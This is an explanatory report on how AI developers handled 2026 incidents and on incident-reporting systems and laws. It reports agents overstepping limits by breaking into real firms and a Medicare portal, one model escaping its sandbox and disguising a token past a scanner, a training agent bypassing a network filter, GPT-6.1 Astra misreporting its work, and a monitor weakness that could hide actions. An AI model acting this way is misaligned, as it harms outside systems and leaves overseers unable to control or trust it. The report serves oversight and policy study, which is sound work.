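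Google had known about the intrusions since the end of July but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google thought the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. Google compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company pays outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. The comparison is poor because the owner of the system agrees to a bug bounty in advance. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that AI models were leaving their permitted bounds and carrying out real attacks.

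Google also said that Gemini, its AI model, had "acted appropriately" by stopping each time it recognised a real system. One of Anthropic's AI models had stopped in the same way. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the original stop may have been luck. The three runs in which Gemini stopped are therefore weak evidence of how often it would stop.

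The delay probably did little harm to other developers, because Irregular had already warned its customers. Google also says it notified the affected companies, but doesn't say when. The delay mattered more to outsiders trying to judge how common such incidents were, because for seven weeks they knew of only three affected developers.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, which did not involve Irregular, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine and left it free to use the internet. The agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although it had been expected to read public pages. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government considers the impact minor.

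OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of old runs that it began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions" of runs. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

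The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A review of that size takes time, and a false report of an intrusion would waste the recipient's effort. But a company can say in its first notice that the facts are provisional. Anthropic told two of its victims within three days and corrected its explanation later.

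OpenAI emailed the notice at 2:42 am to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They then had to verify the flaw, and confirmed it on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

Both organisations contributed to this delay. OpenAI could have telephoned a senior official, and Services Australia could have checked the inbox more often. The email's wording may also have slowed the response. It described a "security vulnerability", a familiar category that prompts staff to test for a weakness, although it also explained what the AI model had done. If the heading had reported an intrusion, the email might have gone to people who investigate break-ins.

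### Could anyone outside have noticed?

The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected nothing. Services Australia also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But Hugging Face found its intruders itself. Weaker defences may explain the missed intrusions. Irregular says that the real site its tests hit lacked several common security practices, and the Medicare portal was a dated system. Agents looking for an easy way in will tend to reach systems whose owners are least likely to notice.

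A victim that notices an intruder may not know that it came from a company's test. In the Mythos 5 incident, the AI model published harmful software on a public registry. The registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Outsiders had caught part of the problem, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own logs. Developers could help victims trace an intrusion to a test by publishing the network addresses their tests use and a contact who answers at any hour. This would not help when an agent reaches its target through someone else's service.

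Users didn't discover the intrusions either, because the intrusions happened during tests and not in conversations with the public. Journalists sped up Google's disclosure and possibly Meta's, but both companies already knew about the intrusions. Any incidents that neither the developers nor the victims have noticed would have the longest delays, so the intervals in the table probably understate how long discovery takes.

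Australia's rapid review of the Medicare incident recommended that companies report breaches and other harms caused by AI within a fixed time. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one for a new safety regulator. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had not broken any current law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies that report in time would probably receive some protection from penalties, though the length of the reporting period was still unclear.

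## Test results that stopped a release or a training run in 2026

OpenAI let its ExploitGym run continue after the 27 June alert, but at other times in 2026 it stopped work because of unwelcome results. It withdrew a long-running AI model from internal use, paused the training of its most capable models in September, and cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship.

| | Long-running model | Training run of 20 September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
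| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Several incidents in which the model got round restrictions | An alert that an agent had reached an outside chatbot | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations |
| Who received it | Apparently the staff who used and monitored it | A human reviewer | Safety researchers |
| Who decided to stop | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time to decision | Unknown | About 2.5 hours for the run, at most 5 days for the wider pause | Unknown |
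| Cost accepted | Internal use, for an unknown period | The model in that run, and 6 to 11 days of frontier training | The October release |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The public accounts of these three decisions don't identify who made them.

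### The model that kept trying

The long-running model could work on one problem for hours or days, and OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment, then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. In another case, the model disguised a login token to get it past a security scanner and told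 the user it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. This works better for clearing false alarms than for stopping a model that is about to succeed, because the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

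Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill in its computing environment, but it timed out. The low rating is defensible if the damage would have stayed inside that environment. Rating such an event as minor because the command failed would be a bad habit, since this is how organisations come to accept near misses.

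OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It had restored access several weeks earlier, so the pause came before the breach. One part of the company was therefore acting on strange behaviour at roughly the same time as another part was leaving it unaddressed.

### The alert of 20 September

In the September incident, an agent in training had to find information about the writer of a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which relays OpenAI's report of 25 September, the agent sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 more. Fourteen of these contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get fuller access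 to the web.

The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A reviewer acknowledged it, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's escalation protocol expected staff to pause within 30 minutes unless they could show that an alert was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the protocol applied to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably covered this run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

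TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) used the phrase "kill switch failed" in its headline. That wording is stronger than Business Standard's account of OpenAI's report, in which the run did not stop automatically as expected, and this caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff then stopped it by hand. Neither Business Standard nor Mint reports that the agent interfered with the shutdown.

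Suppose a reviewer thinks an alert has an even chance of being real, and knows that the automatic stop, when working, acts on 95% of real escapes and 5% of false alarms. If a working stop does not act, the chance that the alert is real falls from 50% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.475), or 5%. If the stop is broken, its failure to act is not evidence either way, and the chance is still 50%. The more staff trust an automatic stop, the more its failure will mislead them, so a reviewer should check that it is working before being reassured when it does not act.

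In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. The response to the alert then went wrong, and OpenAI's stated assumptions do not cover that step.

OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than earlier ones, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). It still responded more broadly than it had after the Hugging Face breach, when by its own account it paused only some of its frontier training. This time it abandoned the model in the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause makes sense if the other runs relied on the same assumption about the network, because the incident would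 then be evidence about all of them.

### How the pause ended

Training resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September. OpenAI's report says the company decided on the wider pause after stopping the affected run, so that pause may have been as short as six days.

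OpenAI had decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found badly configured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and used these to get out, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were meant to be separated from. OpenAI says it fixed what they found, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

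That carefully limited claim does not rule out routes that a monitor would detect, and on 20 September a monitor did detect the agent, yet the run went on for hours. The most relevant evidence would be a series of unannounced drills, timed from alert to stop. The Tribune mentions improvements to the shutdown systems but no drills. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines OpenAI issued that same month include an alert that pages an on-call person and automatically pauses the run, which is roughly what had failed.

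Outside confirmation is limited. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

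In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI commits to training frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an aspiration.

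### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the September incident. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short because it did not always tell users accurately what it had done and because it pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The long-running model had shown the same trade-off, since the persistence that helps a model solve hard problems also leads it to find ways around restrictions.

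After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public evidence that it can. The objection to launching Astra was a test result, so nobody had to defend an impression against good scores, as the GPT-4o testers did.

Pulling Astra 6.1 was probably not the hardest test of the promise, though. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman put the decision in the "normal course" category, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a risk, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to pull it. With GPT-4o, commercial and safety reasons conflicted because users liked the flattery.

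OpenAI cancelled the October launch a day before its annual developer conference, but it hoped to train later versions from the same base model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The problem may be less severe in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Scores for all three versions on the two evaluations that stopped GPT-6.1 would settle this, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive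 Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not identify those evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

Cancelling a release does not remove the risk inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees describe some unreleased models as harder to control and say some may never be released. Neither company has announced a general halt.

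### Why these signals got through

*A threshold set beforehand* fits the GPT-6.1 Astra case best. In September OpenAI described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that applied before staff could use GPT-6 Astra internally, and Jain said GPT-6.1 had missed a bar. With a bar like this, staff don't have to argue against a launch the night before, as Thiokol's engineers did. But OpenAI paused the long-running model over failures that none of its evaluations covered, and on 20 September a clear 30-minute limit did not lead to a stop in that time.

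*A named owner* has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has said who decided. The September confusion suggests that ownership matters, though, because the reviewer had the alert but may not have known whether stopping the run was their decision.

*A recognised category* explains more, but the June alert also belonged to one, suspicious network traffic, and the run continued. The difference is that ExploitGym asked agents to hack, so signs of hacking had an innocent explanation. An agent looking up a blogger has no innocent reason to tunnel out to a chatbot. OpenAI called the long-running model's failures novel, but the model had published its work on a public site and written openly that it was evading a scanner. The signal was difficult to explain away in all three cases, and this seems to distinguish them from June better than the category does.

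*Public attention after July* cannot explain the first pause, which came earlier, but it may well have contributed to the other two. The pause after the Hugging Face breach had lasted two weeks, with one large run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's account of preparing Astra. By late September, OpenAI had experience with pausing, and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development. Public attention could explain why a less severe incident led to a broader response. But new monitors and rules also came in over the summer, and two later cases are too few to separate their effects from those of public attention.

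The two September decisions were largely responses to familiar signals, so they show little about whether unfamiliar ones change decisions. By then, an agent reaching the internet was the failure everyone at OpenAI was looking for, and the company already measured deception. The long-running model is a partial exception, because OpenAI acted on behaviour that its tests had not anticipated. But the incidents were conspicuous, and OpenAI had made odd behaviour easier to notice by giving the model to a limited group and watching them use it. None of the three cases resembles the first note on the message board in May, which was easy to miss, harmless in itself and did not fit any category.

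### What successes and disasters can't show

Investigators who study only disasters cannot tell which practices prevent them, because of selection bias. The chart of damaged shuttle flights had this flaw. Selection bias can hide the value of good practices as well as the danger of bad ones. For example, a company that had one disaster with a 30-minute rule might have had three without it.

Adding successes helps only if someone outside the company chooses them. Suppose one developer receives 40 serious warnings a year and acts on 30, while another receives 40 and acts on 4. If each publishes three accounts of a responsible pause, outsiders can't tell them apart. OpenAI has reasons to publicise its pauses. It says the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and cites it as an example of choices it makes without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. OpenAI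 wants common standards that would remove that disadvantage. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the companies' safety views are genuine but that commercial considerations also matter a great deal.

A stopped release is also limited as evidence because nobody can observe what the model would have done in public. Stopping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a success for throughput even if the model would have been harmless, because a bad result reached a decision and changed it.

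Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. A more modest step would be to let outsiders examine how companies make such decisions, including decisions to go ahead with a run or a release. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

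The terms are less suited to tracing warnings. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. Investigators would mostly need such discussions to learn whether a reviewer understood an alert or thought they had the right to stop a run. The four claims Apollo will assess cover whether models subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone could detect it, but not what staff do after detecting it.

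## Voluntary incident reporting: the aviation system and its AI counterparts

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what its assessors can publish from conversations with staff. Airline crews and mechanics in the United States can share what they see more freely through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which since 1976 has removed names from their reports and passed the information on to the rest of the industry.

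### A near miss that only one airline heard about

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

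The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following spring. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would not trust a programme run by the agency that fines pilots and suspends their licences. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots, to collect the reports. NASA opened the system in April 1976. Ten years later, warnings inside NASA failed to stop the *Challenger* launch, so an agency can evidently run a good reporting system for another industry while its own managers miss what their engineers know.

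### From a report to an alert

Anyone can file a report. The reporter describes the event in their own words and gives their name on a separate strip of the form. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may call the reporter if something is unclear.

If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can alert whoever can fix it, leaving out identifying details. They also combine reports of the same event and select some reports for a public database. NASA returns the name strip to the reporter as a receipt, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. But it forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

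The receipt matters because it can protect a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use the reports for enforcement, again except for crimes and accidents. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source and find the pilot at fault. It will then impose no fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
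- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a good reason to write it down quickly, whether or not anyone else noticed.

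NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports.

One alert from 2023 concerned Gipper, a radio beacon used for navigation. Aircraft waiting near a beacon fly a loop called a holding pattern. The FAA's charting staff investigated and found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop at Gipper. A pilot and a controller could each have followed their own chart correctly and expected the aircraft to be in different places. The FAA said it was informing the control centre in Chicago and should have the charts corrected by 5 October.

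This is a discrepancy in the sense used here, and it would be worth reporting even if nobody had broken a rule or been hurt. The FAA invites reports of "actual or potential discrepancies and deficiencies", and reporters don't need to know which category a problem belongs to, because analysts classify it afterwards. In another case, an alert questioned the markings on a piece of pavement at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, so a system that accepted only violations would have excluded the report. But the airport also said it would enlarge the painted X and move it so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an active taxiway.

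### Unknown rates and optional responses

As with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units, the number of reports cannot show how often something happens. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but the drop does not indicate whether each flight became safer. The promise of immunity also encourages people to report their own slips, so these may be over-represented.

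Close calls near Washington's Reagan National Airport show how far reports can fall short of incidents. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) examined six reporting systems for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Together, the systems held an average of just over 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. One surveillance database showed 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year. Even if every report described one of these encounters, the reports would cover only about a quarter of them. The army's own reporting system contained no reports of such close calls.

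The reports were still informative because they described the crowded airspace, the communication problems and the helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes. But the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data, access differed between systems, and there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Price also found that controllers feared retaliation for raising safety issues. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA did not analyse the available data sufficiently, take timely action or act on recommendations from local controllers.

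The FAA could have checked the reports against surveillance data, which independently recorded how close aircraft were coming. This makes overlooking the reports harder to excuse, although eighteen a year are easy to miss when ASRS alone receives about 100,000, and they stand out more after a collision. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that the FAA could have used the voluntary reports "any time".

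ASRS can ask the recipient of an alert to look into a problem, but it cannot make them act. An older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that recipients replied to between 24% and 36% of alerts and notices each year from 1999 to 2006. These figures are old, and whether a recipient replied does not show whether they fixed the problem. But because most alerts received no reply, NASA would often not have known whether the recipient had understood the warning.

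Reading the reports also costs money. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that NASA fully processed only about 20% of them, with roughly ten part-time experts and a budget that had been flat since 1997. Any AI incident reporting system that makes it easy to file reports would need funding for enough people to read them.

### Databases of AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of ASRS, though aviation directly inspired one of the best-known attempts to build one. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept repeating mistakes because nobody maintained a collective memory of AI failures. He started the AI Incident Database to provide one. Members of the public submit cases and editors review them, but the material comes mainly from news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

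The database accepts events that created a tangible risk of harm, so near misses count. But a near miss has to become public before anyone can submit it, and most near misses inside a company never do. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026 could not have appeared in the database until OpenAI or a journalist wrote about it. No one at the company involved has to respond to an entry.

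The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which also relies on news coverage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the monitor as an AI counterpart to reporting systems in other fields. The OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the monitor can include near misses too. An entry does not oblige anyone to respond.

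Both collections are useful for studying harms that are already known. However, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw incident counts cannot distinguish a more harmful AI system from a more widely used one, and recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. If a chatbot with 100 million users appears in 30 incidents and one with 5 million users appears in 10, the second has fewer incidents but more than six times as many per user.

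A confidential exchange among developers could cover events that never make the news. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily tell whether members report near misses to one another or what a member has to do when it receives a report. The best-documented exchange of 2026 was Irregular's improvised warning to its customers about the intrusions.

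Some proposals would improve the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft standard form with fields for the AI model's version, its level of autonomy, its connections to other tools and any known safeguards. These details would help investigators compare cases. But the form puts an asterisk, the usual sign of a required field, next to "Impacted parties" and the suspected contributing factors. An engineer who had found the first note on OpenAI's message board could not have filled in either field. A form for reporting discrepancies should allow the answers "nobody yet" and "I don't know".

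*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) instead treats the agents as possible reporters. It proposes tools that agents could use to collect information and file reports, with filters to keep out spurious ones. The few agents that considered alerting a human in July might have used such a tool.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew seven design choices from the literature and used them to classify reporting systems in nine US industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The choices are the system's purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether the law requires reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

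They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone responsible. The two purposes call for opposite designs, since people stop volunteering information if it may lead to a fine. A government that wants both may need two systems. Under ASRS, the FAA handles punishment, and an agency that cannot punish collects the reports.

Wei and Heim also make a strong case for including near misses. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that recorded only major harm would have missed more than 99% of those incidents. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases, whereas most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that have the logs.

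The study describes how reporting systems work but doesn't measure whether any feature prevents accidents. Wei and Heim acknowledge that they have not weighed the costs and benefits. They also started from industries with robust systems, which makes it hard to tell which features matter, just as studying only disasters would. NASA likewise concedes that the accidents its system has prevented are "unknowable".

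A copy of ASRS struggled in the rail industry. NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some left because they thought it ineffective. The company count may understate how many workers the system covered, since railroads vary greatly in size. Even so, it had the same trusted host as ASRS and also promised confidentiality, so those two features cannot be enough for a reporting system to succeed. Wei and Heim attribute part of ASRS's success to the FAA involving the industry early in its design.

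### Recording overrides automatically

All of these systems depend on someone being willing to write a report. In *AI Epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes collecting the information without a report. When an AI model advises a doctor or loan officer, software would record the question, the advice and the reasons given for it. It would also record whether the expert followed the advice and, if not, what they did instead. The software would extract this information from the systems in which experts already enter their decisions. Experts would still have to activate an override control and confirm the final text, but they would not have to fill in a separate form.

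If cancer specialists kept rejecting one kind of recommendation, the pattern would become visible even if each specialist thought their own case too minor to report. The method could also help where people keep quiet for fear of being seen as troublemakers.

The evidence so far is slight. Tempest-Walters tried the scoring method on 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with treatment plans by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The overrides came from the published record of an earlier study, so the trial did not test whether the software can capture them in practice. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every plan from 1 to 3. The specialists had the highest average for following the guidelines (2.53, against 2.16 for GPT-4), but they scored lower than GPT-4 on support from evidence (1.95 against 2.11).

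Tempest-Walters explains that the AI judge could credit only evidence in the guideline document, while the specialists often relied on knowledge from elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for detecting discrepancies, because an expert who knows something the guideline leaves out may have the best reason to override the advice, and the judge would mark that reason as poorly supported.

An expert who doesn't notice a mistake won't override it. The software would then record agreement, at least until a bad outcome revealed the mistake, and the approvals of a reviewer who approves everything would seem to prove that the AI model is reliable. If the experts share a prejudice, their overrides will make that prejudice look like good practice. Tempest-Walters lists an address at a compliance firm whose name also appears in the proposed recording format, which is another reason for independent tests.

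A frontier developer could apply the idea to its own alarms by recording every alert, who acknowledged it and how long the run continued. For 20 September, such a log would show how long the run continued after the alert, but not what the reviewer was thinking. Unlike ASRS, it would also identify the reviewer, so staff might learn to clear alerts in whatever way looks best on the log. Asking the reviewer for a confidential account as well would take little effort and could supply their reasons.

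### Would the aviation model work for AI?

According to Wei and Heim, writers who recommend voluntary incident reporting for AI most often cite the FAA's system as a model. Wei and Heim think it is unclear whether that model suits AI.

Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so an analyst can remove the names from a report and it is still useful. A report that 1,200 test agents had built a message board could have come from only a handful of companies, and removing the details that identify the company might also remove the lesson. However, getting six companies to agree on terms should be less work than recruiting 800 railroads, though a single refusal would leave a much larger gap.

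Trade secrets are an obstacle to some reports. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to disclose their training data and technical features, and that competition may discourage voluntary reporting. They also list antitrust law among the issues a government would need to clarify. But the most useful warning in the Irregular case, that the test environment was open to the internet, involved no trade secrets. OpenAI's belief that training had reinforced its agents' habit of improvising message channels is more sensitive, and other developers could learn more from it.

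Voluntary reporting depends less on a common vocabulary than compulsory reporting does. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and a compulsory system would need one so that companies knew what they had to report. In ASRS, reporters describe what happened and analysts then categorise the reports. This approach requires analysts who can recognise an important oddity. NASA can hire retired pilots, but many of the people who could judge whether a note between two AI agents is ordinary are employed by the companies that would be filing the reports.

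AI also lacks an obvious host for a reporting system. NASA knew aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The UK's AI Security Institute knows frontier models and is not a regulator, but it relies on companies for early access to the models it tests. METR has similar expertise and also depends on developers for access, so either might be reluctant to press a developer that ignored an alert. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but Wei and Heim observe that the AI industry has virtually no unions.

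The immunity may be the hardest feature to copy. The FAA can offer pilots protection they value because it controls their licences. AI engineers have no such licence. They are more likely to risk dismissal, and their company a lawsuit, and a host like NASA could prevent neither. Legislators could keep voluntary reports out of court, and some evidence suggests this would help. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports had this legal protection.

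Any protection would need exceptions, or a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it. The FAA excludes crimes and accidents. Under similar terms, the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been too serious to qualify. The first notes on the message board would have been suitable for a report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to see them and think them worth writing up.

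## Legal duties to report AI incidents in California, New York and the European Union

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The two American laws mostly apply only after people have died or been injured, so they often would not require a developer to report that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into another company.

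California's duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Gray and Noveroske, two lawyers who summarised the law for companies. New York's duty comes from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed a broader version in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

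The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, but providers may show that they comply in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes as systems that EU legislators consider a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

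| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose AI | EU, high-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for AI models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of AI models with systemic risk | Providers of the systems |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and widespread infringements |
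| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities |
| What the recipient may do | Review reports and pass them to other authorities | The same, and issue rules | Request information, demand access to an AI model or order a recall | Take corrective measures |
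| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

The dates in the last column come from the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In California and New York, developers must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

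California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but under these provisions only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for failing to report. For a company just above that threshold, California's maximum fine equals 0.2% of annual revenue.

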